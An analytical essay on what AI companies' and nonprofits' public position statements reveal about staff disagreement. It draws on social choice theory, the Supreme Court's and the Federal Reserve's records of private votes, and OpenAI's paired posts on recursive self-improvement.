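# What AI organizations' public position statements reveal about internal disagreement

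## Who speaks for an AI organization, and what consensus would mean

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and nonprofits that study its dangers or campaign about them, regularly write publicly about how risky they think the technology is, which laws they would support, and what they will do before releasing a new model. A position statement is a text in which an organization says, in its own name, what it believes or favours. The house view is the position given in such a statement, which the organization treats as its own whether or not all its members hold it.

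Such texts usually present the organization as a single believer, but a few people draft sentences beginning "OpenAI believes" or "Anthropic believes" that describe thousands. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A sentence about what OpenAI believes can accurately describe company policy without showing how many of those 4,500 employees would agree with it. Internal dissent is members' disagreement with the organization's official view, whether or not they voice it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it lies behind any given statement.

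### The organizations, and who can commit them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits everyone. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 it reorganized both. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is now a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace any of them at any time.

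Formally, then, the Foundation has final authority. But *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the two boards are almost identical and that their members largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the Foundation's safety and security committee "supposedly" has its own effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release.

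The body entitled to speak for an AI organization may not prevail, as happened at OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and announced on the company's website that it had lost confidence in him. Employees and investors objected, and he was back five days later. During those five days, much of the company was working to overturn its official position on him.

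Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It went public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the remaining employees get a class of stock that votes only on certain questions. The employees' vote may still matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who went through the filing at length, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders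 and employees together can overrule the trust.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most owners of the founders' share cannot agree on how to cast its votes, the votes follow the split among public shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers therefore planned for a divided leadership, but readers of a text that begins "Anthropic believes" have no comparable way to learn of a division.

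Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes research and safety documents under its own name, but Google usually issues the positions on legislation. The laboratory's employees may therefore be associated with positions that people elsewhere in the company wrote. At Meta, which also builds AI models, the founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can commit the company more or less alone.

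The nonprofits are far smaller. Some mainly do research, such as GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and METR, which measures what AI models can do. Others campaign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for a halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans, and the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute organize public statements about the risks. An executive director who answers to a board can normally take a position on the organization's behalf. In an organization with a few dozen people or fewer, the person who drafts that position may make up a noticeable share of the staff.

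Below the board and chief executive, authority is divided by subject. The chief executive delegates authority to policy staff to negotiate with legislators and write the company's comments on bills. Research leads decide which scientific claims their teams will endorse. Neither group can usually commit the organization on the other's subjects, which is one reason a company's technical papers and its lobbying, produced by partly separate groups, can sound different.

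### The forms a statement takes

The unsigned company post is the plainest form of public position statement. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), for example, lists "OpenAI" as its author. It treats employees' own political activity as speech in a personal capacity, meaning that they aren't speaking for the organization. Readers of an unsigned post know who vouches for it, but not who wrote it, approved it or argued against it.

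When a chief executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei publishes a long essay on AI under his own name, the opinions are clearly his, but it is uncertain whether they are also the company's. Readers tend to assume they are, with some reason, since he can steer the company towards them.

A research paper's named authors vouch for its results. Twenty authors from one laboratory were all willing to appear on the paper, but some may have disliked a sweeping sentence in the conclusion and let it pass. The author list shows even less about what colleagues who did not work on the paper think. The organization may also have had to approve the text before it appeared, a step known as publication review.

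A safety policy is a company's account of how it will assess and limit the dangers of its models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has a table that lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. Its industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet that standard but cannot guarantee it, and that in general it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The policy also treats the goals in Anthropic's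 safety roadmaps as public targets rather than hard commitments. An employee could support the plans and think the recommendations far too weak, or the reverse. The policy has also gone through nine versions since September 2023, so a claim that staff agree with it should specify which version.

An organization's legislative positions are its views on which laws it would support or oppose. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* groups its positions under headings such as youth safety, deepfakes and energy, and refers readers to the company's Global Affairs team for more. Some of its statements are so broad that it is hard to imagine more than a few people at OpenAI objecting, such as the idea that everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates. Colleagues would disagree about whether to support a particular bill, and their agreement with a broad statement is almost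 no evidence that they agree on the bill.

Securities filings differ from all of these because US law makes a company, its directors and the officers who sign liable to investors for materially false statements, and lawyers shape every line. Anthropic announced its first, confidential submission in two short paragraphs published under Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which restricts what a company may say about a planned offering. Readers have described the full filing of October 2026 differently. Lichtenberg notes its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and that the company plays the danger down. He also reads the filing as ruling out Anthropic carrying out most of the Pacing the Frontier proposals on its own. Both descriptions can be right, but a filing's tone is poor evidence of what anyone at the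 company believes, because liability and convention can explain most of it.

Every organization that signs a joint statement must accept every sentence in it, which pushes the wording towards what the most reluctant signatory will agree to. The statement may therefore understate the views of the other organizations and their leaders.

### Sincerity, disagreement and compliance

Critics of AI companies often conflate three complaints that require different evidence: that leaders don't believe what they say (sincerity), that members hold a range of views the official position doesn't reflect (disagreement), and that the organization's conduct doesn't match its statements (compliance).

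Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause raises all of these questions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer contained the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes two people explaining the change. A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

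Whether Anthropic broke its word is a question about compliance, and an awkward one, since the company rewrote the pledge in public and gave its reasons. Whether its leaders meant the pledge when they made it in 2023 is a question about sincerity. How many of its employees wanted to keep the pledge in February 2026 is a question about disagreement. The explanations of one director and one executive, however frank, do not show how many did. Both could have been sincere, and the company could have followed its new policy faithfully, even if half the staff opposed the change.

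Only disagreement bears directly on consensus, but insincere statements and broken promises can also affect it indirectly. A chief executive who privately doubts the organization's official position is an important dissenter. Employees who conclude that the company has broken a promise may turn against a policy they used to support.

### Four meanings of consensus

Consensus means agreement among members, but people use the word in at least four ways. It can mean that every member agrees, that more than half agree, that the leaders agree, or only that nobody has openly objected, which doesn't require any agreement.

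Larkfield, an invented company, has 1,000 employees, eight of whom run it. It announces that it "believes governments should license the most powerful AI models". If every employee answered a poll honestly, 450 would favour licensing, 350 would oppose it and 200 would have no settled view. All eight leaders favour it. They circulated a draft of the statement for a week and received comments only on its punctuation.

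The story could change in either of two ways. In the first, a single engineer posts an objection on the company's internal forum. In the second, nobody posts anything, but 200 of the 350 opponents quietly find other jobs and Larkfield doesn't replace them. Of the 800 remaining employees, 450, or 56%, are in favour.

| Meaning of consensus | Larkfield at first | After one engineer objects | After 200 opponents leave |
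|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Majority | Fails (45%) | Fails (45%) | Passes (56%) |
| Agreement among leaders | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No open objection | Passes | Fails | Passes |

No one at Larkfield changes their mind, yet the engineer's post ends one kind of consensus and the departures create another. At the start, a spokesperson could truthfully say that the leadership was united and that no one had objected, while a journalist who had the poll could truthfully report that most employees did not support the policy.

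The answer also depends on whom one counts. If Larkfield has a safety team of 60 and 50 of them are among the opponents, the people who know most about the subject are heavily against the company's position, which the company-wide figure doesn't show. "Leaders" can also refer to different groups. At OpenAI, the word might mean Altman and his senior executives, the company's directors, or the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in 2026. OpenAI's statement that the board unanimously approved the financial terms of the 2025 restructuring applies only to the directors, not to the staff.

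The absence of open objection is the easiest of the four for an organization to obtain and the least informative. People stay quiet because they agree, have no opinion, missed the email, or expect trouble if they object, and an outsider can't tell which.

Outsiders almost never get an honest poll of an organization's members, so they have to rely on other evidence. Theory and the history of other institutions suggest when a group's stated view will diverge from its members' views. Published texts sometimes disclose a division, and approval rules and contracts determine who may speak at all. Other evidence includes leaked messages, court records, resignations, dismissals, open letters by current staff, surveys and political donations. Some nonprofits also print their disagreements alongside their conclusions.

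## Theory and history: how a group's stated view can differ from its members' views

A group can publish a view that most of its members reject, even when no one lies or miscounts. Philosophers and economists have described several ways this can happen. Most involve pressure on members to go along, but one requires only that members reason well and disagree.

### Majorities that do not add up

In a hypothetical case, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if the contract was valid and his conduct broke its terms. Judge 1 accepts both points and finds him liable. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but that he didn't break its terms. Judge 3 thinks he broke its terms but that the contract was never valid. Two of the three judges accept each point, yet two also think he isn't liable. The court will therefore find him not liable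 if it votes on the verdict directly, but liable if it votes on each point and draws the conclusion from those votes.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) took this example from legal scholars and argued that the same problem can affect any group that has to give connected reasons for what it does. An AI company that justifies itself on safety grounds is such a group. Let P be "careful developers can make frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) safe" and Q be "our presence at the frontier makes rivals safer". Suppose everyone at the company agrees that it should build frontier AI if both are true and not otherwise.

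| | P: careful developers can make frontier AI safe | Q: our presence makes rivals safer | Conclusion: we should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee B | Yes | No | No |
| Employee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a company of 900 people divided evenly among these three outlooks, 600 would accept P, 600 would accept Q, and 600 would think the company should not be building what it builds. The company could publish one essay defending P and another defending Q, each supported by two thirds of the staff. A reader of both essays would wrongly conclude that the staff support the whole enterprise.

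Longer arguments make the gap wider. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker accepts two of these points and rejects a different one. Every point wins by two votes to one, yet all three workers reject the sacrifice. The case for building frontier AI can easily have a third step as well, such as the claim that somebody will build it anyway.

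List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It affects every method that works for any combination of views members might rationally hold, gives each member equal weight, and applies the same rule to every proposition. No such method can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete, consistent, and closed under logic. Complete means that the group accepts either each proposition or its denial, and closed under logic means that it accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts.

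The proof is short for a group of three. If members have equal weight and the rule is uniform, only the number of supporters can matter. In the table, P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P and so contradicts its rejection of P.

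Real groups avoid the paradox by giving something up, and companies mostly give up equal weight for each member's judgment. List and Pettit note that in many corporate bodies the directors have implicit authority to keep the body's views coherent whatever the members think, though shareholders can revolt. AI companies work roughly this way. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic adds up the staff's judgments to produce a position, so the paradox can't explain how either company arrived at one. It does explain why a coherent official position is weak evidence that the staff's views are coherent. A few people with authority can always produce a coherent position, even though combining 4,500 employees' judgments might produce a contradiction.

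A group can also avoid inconsistency by endorsing only what a very large share of its members accept. If it votes on k propositions, counting each proposition and its denial as one, its views are certain to be consistent when it requires support from more than (k − 1)/k of its members. For the three propositions in the table, that means more than two thirds, or everybody in a group of three. The drawback is that the group has no view on anything contested. List and Pettit think a group that insisted on such agreement would rarely get anything done, though the requirement may suit a coalition that only needs to issue one joint statement.

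Earlier statements also constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut all other spending. An AI company that has published essays and safety policies for years is in a similar position. Its leaders may adopt a view because it follows from what the company has published, even if few of the staff would choose it if they were starting over.

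The paradox cannot arise if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, the supporters all stand to one side of the opponents. The majority's judgments are then those of the member in the middle, who is consistent. If AI employees differed only in how optimistic they were, their majority judgments would therefore be consistent. B and C break this pattern because they oppose the company's work for different reasons. B trusts the engineering but doubts the effect on rivals, and C does the reverse. To find out whether a real company is divided this way, someone would have to ask the same employees about both premises and the conclusion, not just whether they believe in the mission.

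### Committed without believing

Most people would say that a group believes something when most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* defines this "simple summative account" as the view that a group believes that p if and only if all or most of its members believe that p. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejected it, using the example of a college whose library committee and food committee have the same members. All of them think the college serves too much starch, and all of them know that the others think so. But it would be odd to say that the library committee believes the college serves too much starch, since the committee has never discussed the matter.

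Shared belief is therefore not enough for a group belief, and Gilbert argued that it isn't necessary either. A poetry discussion group can settle on an interpretation of a line and let it stand as the group's reading, even if some or all of the members privately prefer another. In *Modelling Collective Belief*, Gilbert (1987) called her alternative the joint acceptance model. In this model, a group believes p when its members have openly committed themselves, together, to letting p stand as the group's view, whatever they privately think.

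The commitment does affect how members may talk. If someone contradicts the group's view while speaking as a member, the others have a reason to complain, but not if that person first says "personally, I think." AI company employees use the same device when they write on social media that they speak in a personal capacity. Their need for it suggests they accept that a company view exists and binds them in some settings, but readers can't tell from the disclaimer whether they share that view.

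OpenAI's two boards closely resemble Gilbert's committees, because the Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members. These people could commit one board to a view that they have never adopted on the other. A reporter who asked what "the directors" believe would have to specify which board they meant.

Philosophers have questioned whether Gilbert's account describes belief at all. Townsend, in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, worries that a commitment to "doing something as a body" sounds like an agreement to act in a certain way, and proposes that members instead commit jointly to p as true. Others classify what Gilbert describes as acceptance, which people can adopt because it serves a purpose, much as a defence lawyer acts as if the client is innocent. If "OpenAI believes" in a position statement records an acceptance that serves the company's goals,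 the sentence can be honest and still carry no information about the staff's private opinions.

The model fits some organizations better than others. The board of a small nonprofit, or a dozen researchers there who debate a draft together, can jointly accept a position in Gilbert's full sense. An engineer who first learns of her company's view on a bill from its website has not jointly committed to that view. At most, she agreed when she took the job that certain people could speak for the company.

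### Misstating one's view, and leaving

Joint acceptance involves no deceit, because the members of the poetry group may know that they privately disagree. The economist Timur Kuran studied groups whose members don't know this about each other. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one does not hold, because of social or material pressure. In his model, a person deciding what to say considers the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. In a large group, one voice seldom changes the outcome, so people usually decide by weighing their reputation against the satisfaction of honesty.

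People who feign agreement also mislead their colleagues about what others think. If 400 people in a company of 1,000 privately oppose a policy and 390 of them appear to agree in meetings, each of the 390 may think that hardly anyone shares their doubts, and so may the chief executive. A leader can then sincerely but wrongly say that the company is united, and an internal survey won't correct the mistake unless employees trust that their answers are anonymous. Kuran's best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where the fall of the regimes in 1989 surprised both their opponents and their supporters.

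Falsification at an AI company can hide either alarm or skepticism about the danger, depending on who is listening. A worried engineer may sound confident in front of executives, and a safety researcher whose teammates all talk gravely about extinction may keep quiet about thinking the risk is far-fetched.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when they think their organization is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improvement (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways performed badly despite competition from trucks, and he concluded that the competition was part of the reason. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, so the railway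 lost its most useful critics without losing enough money to force a change.

At the invented company Larkfield, the policy gained majority support when 200 of the 350 employees who opposed it left. Hirschman's argument implies that those 200 would tend to be the people who cared most and had the best offers elsewhere. The 150 who stayed would be milder or more dependent on the job, and so less likely to speak up. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people one can observe are not typical of the whole group. The departures would make Larkfield look even more united than the rise in support from 45% to 56% implies.

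Even members who stay and voice their objections may achieve little. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House. Thomson described how officials there treated colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War as official dissenters. The doubters could feel they had done their duty, the others could feel they had heard the opposing case, and everyone could discount an objection they had expected. Similarly, an AI company may truthfully describe its lively internal debate without showing whether that debate ever changes a decision.

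### The arithmetic of speaking out

Outsiders see the critics who speak and want to know how many dissenters there are. A simple formula connects them:

visible critics = number who disagree × chance that each speaks

Six public critics could mean 300 dissenters who each have a 2% chance of speaking out, or 30 who each have a 20% chance. Luck also affects the count, since 300 dissenters with a 2% chance could easily produce anywhere from two to ten critics. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs separate information about how likely dissenters are to speak out, which depends on factors such as their savings, immigration status, friends at work, and whether they are bound by a non-disparagement clause (a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer).

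Silence is evidence of agreement only when people who disagreed would probably have spoken. If D people disagree and each speaks independently with probability p, the probability that nobody speaks is (1 − p)^D. The table compares an organization with 30 dissenters to one with 300.

| Chance that each dissenter speaks | Probability of total silence, 30 dissenters | Probability of total silence, 300 dissenters | How many times likelier silence is with 30 |
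|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54.5% | 0.23% | 234 |
| 0.5% | 86.0% | 22.2% | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 74.1% | 1.3 |

If each dissenter has a 2% chance of speaking, total silence is strong evidence that there aren't 300 of them. At 0.1%, silence is very weak evidence, because even 300 dissenters would probably all say nothing. Someone who argues "if they really disagreed, we would have heard" is assuming a chance of speaking nearer the top of the table, and should justify that assumption.

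Employees' decisions to speak often depend on one another, which the account so far leaves out. Each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. Kuran's example is a society of ten people, each of whom will protest once enough others have. In an office version, one employee will criticize the company regardless, another will once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first person speaks, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the second employee is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, the first person speaks and nobody follows. That small change in one person's caution reduces the number of critics an observer sees from ten to one.

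Silence can also stop being evidence of how many dissenters there are if their decisions to speak are correlated. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody at a company dares to speak, and in the tenth each dissenter has a 20% chance of doing so. The average chance is still 2%. But the probability of total silence is now about 90% whether there are 30 dissenters or 300, so the factor of 234 shrinks to almost exactly 1. An outsider who knew the average and assumed independence would be very confident, without grounds, that there were few dissenters.

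The formula implies that the organization with the most visible dissent may be the most tolerant of criticism rather than the most divided. At Larkfield, 350 people oppose the policy, and if each has a 1% chance of speaking, the public will hear from three or four. At a second invented company of the same size, only 100 people object, but management doesn't punish criticism and each has a 10% chance of speaking, so the public will hear from about ten. A journalist would call the second company the troubled one, though it has fewer than a third as many dissenters.

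Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a company relaxes its rules on speech, the number of employees who criticize it publicly may triple in a year even if nobody's opinion changes. Tolerance is a confounder here because it affects how much people criticize in public independently of how much they disagree. Correcting for it requires records of both private and public opinions from at least one period. AI companies have not supplied such records, but a few older institutions have.

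### The Supreme Court's docket books

The justices of the US Supreme Court vote on a case in a private conference, then draft and circulate opinions before announcing a decision. In the nineteenth century they seldom published dissents. Scholars had long explained this by a "norm of consensus", under which justices who disagreed in private hid it from the public. In *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001) pointed out that nobody had systematic evidence for such a norm, and the justices may simply have agreed.

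To find out, they used the docket books in which Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, recorded the conference votes. If the norm existed, the books should contain divided votes in cases that the Court later decided unanimously, and they did. The rate of dissent was 40% in conference and 9% in the official decisions, so someone who read only the published decisions would have missed more than three quarters of the division.

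Suppressed opinion explains only part of the gap. Weeks could pass between the conference and the decision, and a justice might read a colleague's draft and change his mind. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) covers a later period, the terms from 1934 to 1936, when justices often switched sides in major cases between conference and final vote. The article attributes the Court's fairly high rate of unanimity to justices from earlier Courts who had absorbed a norm that the losers at conference should acquiesce. That is closer to Gilbert's joint acceptance than to persuasion, because the losing justice lets the majority's judgment stand as the Court's.

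Private votes can also lean a different way from public ones. According to *Inside the Taft Court*, which uses docket books from the 1920s, the published opinions make Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and James Clark McReynolds look more favourable to civil rights and civil liberties than their conference votes do. A historian relying only on the opinions would have misjudged these justices' views as well as how much they disagreed.

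The Court's public unanimity collapsed in the early 1940s. *On the Mysterious Demise of Consensual Norms* (Walker, Epstein and Dixon, 1988) describes a sharp and seemingly permanent rise in the rates of concurring and dissenting opinions. The 40% figure from Waite's docket books makes it doubtful that justices only began to disagree then. Much of the increase could have come from justices publishing the kind of disagreement that their predecessors had kept in the conference room, an example of the tolerance problem playing out over decades.

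### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has nineteen participants when every seat is full: seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks. Twelve of the nineteen vote at each meeting. For years the staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. The participants knew about the tapes but thought the staff destroyed them afterwards. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee acknowledged that transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. This gave researchers a verbatim record of officials who had believed they were speaking in private, and a known date when that belief ended.

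*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares meetings before and after that date, using 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997, all chaired by Alan Greenspan. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others gave their opinions, and the voting members then cast official votes. Their shorter account, *The cost of central bank transparency*, reports that participants were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal after 1993, after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

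Meade and Stasavage also checked whether releasing the transcripts changed how members voted, which makes their result more convincing. The committee had always published its official votes, so the release gave members no new reason to vote differently, and the study found no effect on votes. Members did become less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, as one would expect if they had begun to adjust their remarks to match their public votes.

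In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) compared what members said with how they voted over the same years. Voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8% of the time (roughly 86 disagreements), while 7.5% of official votes were dissents (roughly 55). Her original article put the first figure at 28%, but she corrected it after two other economists pointed out the error. The 2008 study covers the same meetings, so the size of its effect, as opposed to its direction, may depend on which coding it used.

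Participants without a vote at that meeting disagreed 19.3% of the time, more often than those with one. They may have felt freer to speak without a vote. But the governors always vote and the non-voters are all regional presidents, so the gap could also reflect differences between governors and regional presidents.

Meade suggests several reasons for members to argue one way and vote the other. A small disagreement may not seem worth a formal dissent. Frequent dissents might weaken the Fed as an institution, and the chairman has to defend the decision before Congress. A member may also speak up to influence the next meeting rather than this one. None of these reasons involves fear, and all could apply to an employee who objects to a draft policy internally but says nothing when the company publishes it.

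Even 11.8% probably underestimates private disagreement, because members gave their opinions in the chairman's presence, after hearing his. In *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025) looked for each participant's preferred policy in transcripts from several decades when participants expected secrecy. Participants often favoured two or three different policies at one meeting, sometimes more, while formal dissents were rare. They had the same staff forecasts but differed mainly in how they thought the economy worked, particularly whether higher interest rates would mostly slow inflation or mostly destroy jobs. Similarly, AI researchers who have the same test results can disagree about how dangerous a model is.

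Members who cast a dissenting vote also had less influence on later decisions than before, even after Howes and colleagues controlled for the substance of their arguments. The committee adopted the chair's preferred change almost one for one, though some chairs tolerated open disagreement more than others. A member who wanted to affect policy over ten years therefore had good reason to save dissent for the few occasions that mattered most. An AI safety researcher who hopes to influence the next model release has much the same reason to dissent selectively.

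In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) dispute the claim that publicity silenced the committee. They argue that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only a little, that the period was short, that new and more moderate members joined during it, and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement. They also measured the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning across all transcripts from 1978 to 2007. It rose from 14.3% before the move to release transcripts to 18.6% after it, but most of the increase began when Greenspan took over in 1987. After they controlled for leadership and other factors, the release of transcripts had no significant effect.

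Their objections about turnover and the short period are fair. But their own measure doesn't settle whether members grew more reluctant to disagree, because a committee can give long, careful reasons for agreeing with its chairman. The measure also wouldn't detect arguments that members had moved into informal talks before the meeting, as some economists think happened.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, fitted a mathematical model of members who care about their reputations to data from 1970 to 2008. They also found that transparency reduced dissent on average, but they estimated that it made correct recommendations more likely overall, chiefly because members suppressed their policy biases to seem competent and impartial. Conformity rose among the governors and fell among the regional presidents. Less dissent is therefore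 compatible with better decisions. A company that hears fewer objections after its internal messages leak has not necessarily become worse at judging risk, but its employees' opinions are harder to infer. Messages that employees wrote before they expected a leak or a lawsuit are better evidence of their opinions than those they wrote afterwards.

### Why an AI company is harder to read

The Court and the Fed committee each have a fixed number of members who must vote on a defined question, so researchers can later open the records and calculate a percentage. When an AI company announces that it supports a bill, its employees have not voted, so there is no hidden tally to find. Many of them may never have formed an opinion. Leaked messages and memoirs will show what some individuals thought, but they will not provide the complete set of votes that made Waite's docket books so useful.

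Justices and employees of AI companies also face different financial risks when they dissent. A justice has life tenure and a salary that the Constitution forbids Congress to cut, so one who dissents loses goodwill and perhaps influence, but not income. Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, so a researcher's damaging public statement could lower the value of her own savings and her colleagues'. She may stay quiet out of self-interest or consideration for them. Either motive makes dissenters less likely to speak, so the same number of visible critics implies a larger number of dissenters.

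Ease of exit probably matters most. A Supreme Court justice or Fed governor who loses a vote has no rival institution to join, so their disagreements stay inside and appear in the institution's records. An AI researcher who dislikes one company's approach can often find similar work at another, or start a company, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Hirschman would expect people who can leave this easily to voice less disagreement. But they also have less reason to fear being dismissed for speaking up, because they can find another job quickly, and it is hard to know in advance which effect is larger.

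If people can change jobs easily, they should also sort themselves by opinion over several years. When people who think a company is reckless leave and people who admire it apply, agreement inside the company can be widespread and sincere. The Court's 40% would then be a poor guide to how much dissent there is behind a laboratory's official view, and could well be too high. But the company's consensus would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because the people who disagreed would be working somewhere else.

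## What the published texts themselves disclose

AI companies have no docket books recording how people voted, but their publications can contain small signs of disagreement. These include the byline, a switch from "we" to "I", a disclaimer, a hedge, an admission that colleagues differ, two inconsistent passages, and a promise in last year's version that is missing from this year's. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which is often the better one.

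### Two OpenAI posts on the same day

On September 6, 2026, three days after releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI published two posts on its website about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. *Research acceleration* (2026) has no named author, and the other post is an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The unsigned post consists mostly of measurements. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, and the company reports "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI with aligned systems, meaning systems that reliably try to do what people want. It promises to slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot adequately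 safeguard.

Pachocki (2026) begins *An Alien Mind* with a night in 2023 that he and a colleague spent at the office, absorbing the thought that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes Pachocki's closing judgement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

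The two posts are compatible. In the company's post, OpenAI promises to slow down if the danger becomes unacceptable but doesn't estimate how near that point is. Pachocki thinks it is near for every laboratory, including OpenAI. An employee who believed the current pace would be safe for another five years could accept everything in the company's post but would have to disagree with Pachocki's.

Readers differed over whether the essay expressed Pachocki's view or OpenAI's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, notes that only the other post carried OpenAI's institutional byline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows the essay's title, treats the essay as an OpenAI communication and wishes the company produced more like it. The essay's byline supports both readings because it gives Pachocki's name followed by his job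 title.

The essay is more likely an opinion that OpenAI was content for people to hear, but did not want to be held to, than a dissent from the company's position. OpenAI published it on its own site, and Constantin relays a report that Sam Altman reposted it and called it important. A chief scientist in open conflict with his employer would probably have had to publish somewhere else. One sentence that Mowshowitz quotes starts with what "OpenAI will continue" to do, including holding back further scaling when necessary, and ends with "I believe broader interventions are required". Pachocki speaks for the company when he promises what it can do by itself, but only for himself when he calls for others to step in. The division isn't complete, because in its unsigned post OpenAI also calls for a legal requirement that companies report their progress towards RSI. The essay may also be in Pachocki's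 name simply because it includes a personal memory of a night at the office, and because people would rather read an essay by a person.

The essay is strong evidence of what Pachocki thinks. He had already signed the July open letter, in which many individuals, mostly AI company employees, asked the US government to pace AI development. The essay is weaker evidence of what Altman thinks, because he can consider it important without agreeing with all of it, and it is almost no evidence of what the other researchers think. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes "an existential debate inside OpenAI" over speed. The two OpenAI employees it quotes, Pachocki and Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, both warn of serious danger, and it names nobody at the company who argued the other side.

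### Disclaimers and pronouns

Many papers and posts by AI company staff include a line saying that the views are the authors' own. This line is informative only if the authors could have left it out. If an employer requires it on everything, it will appear whether or not the company's leaders like the text.

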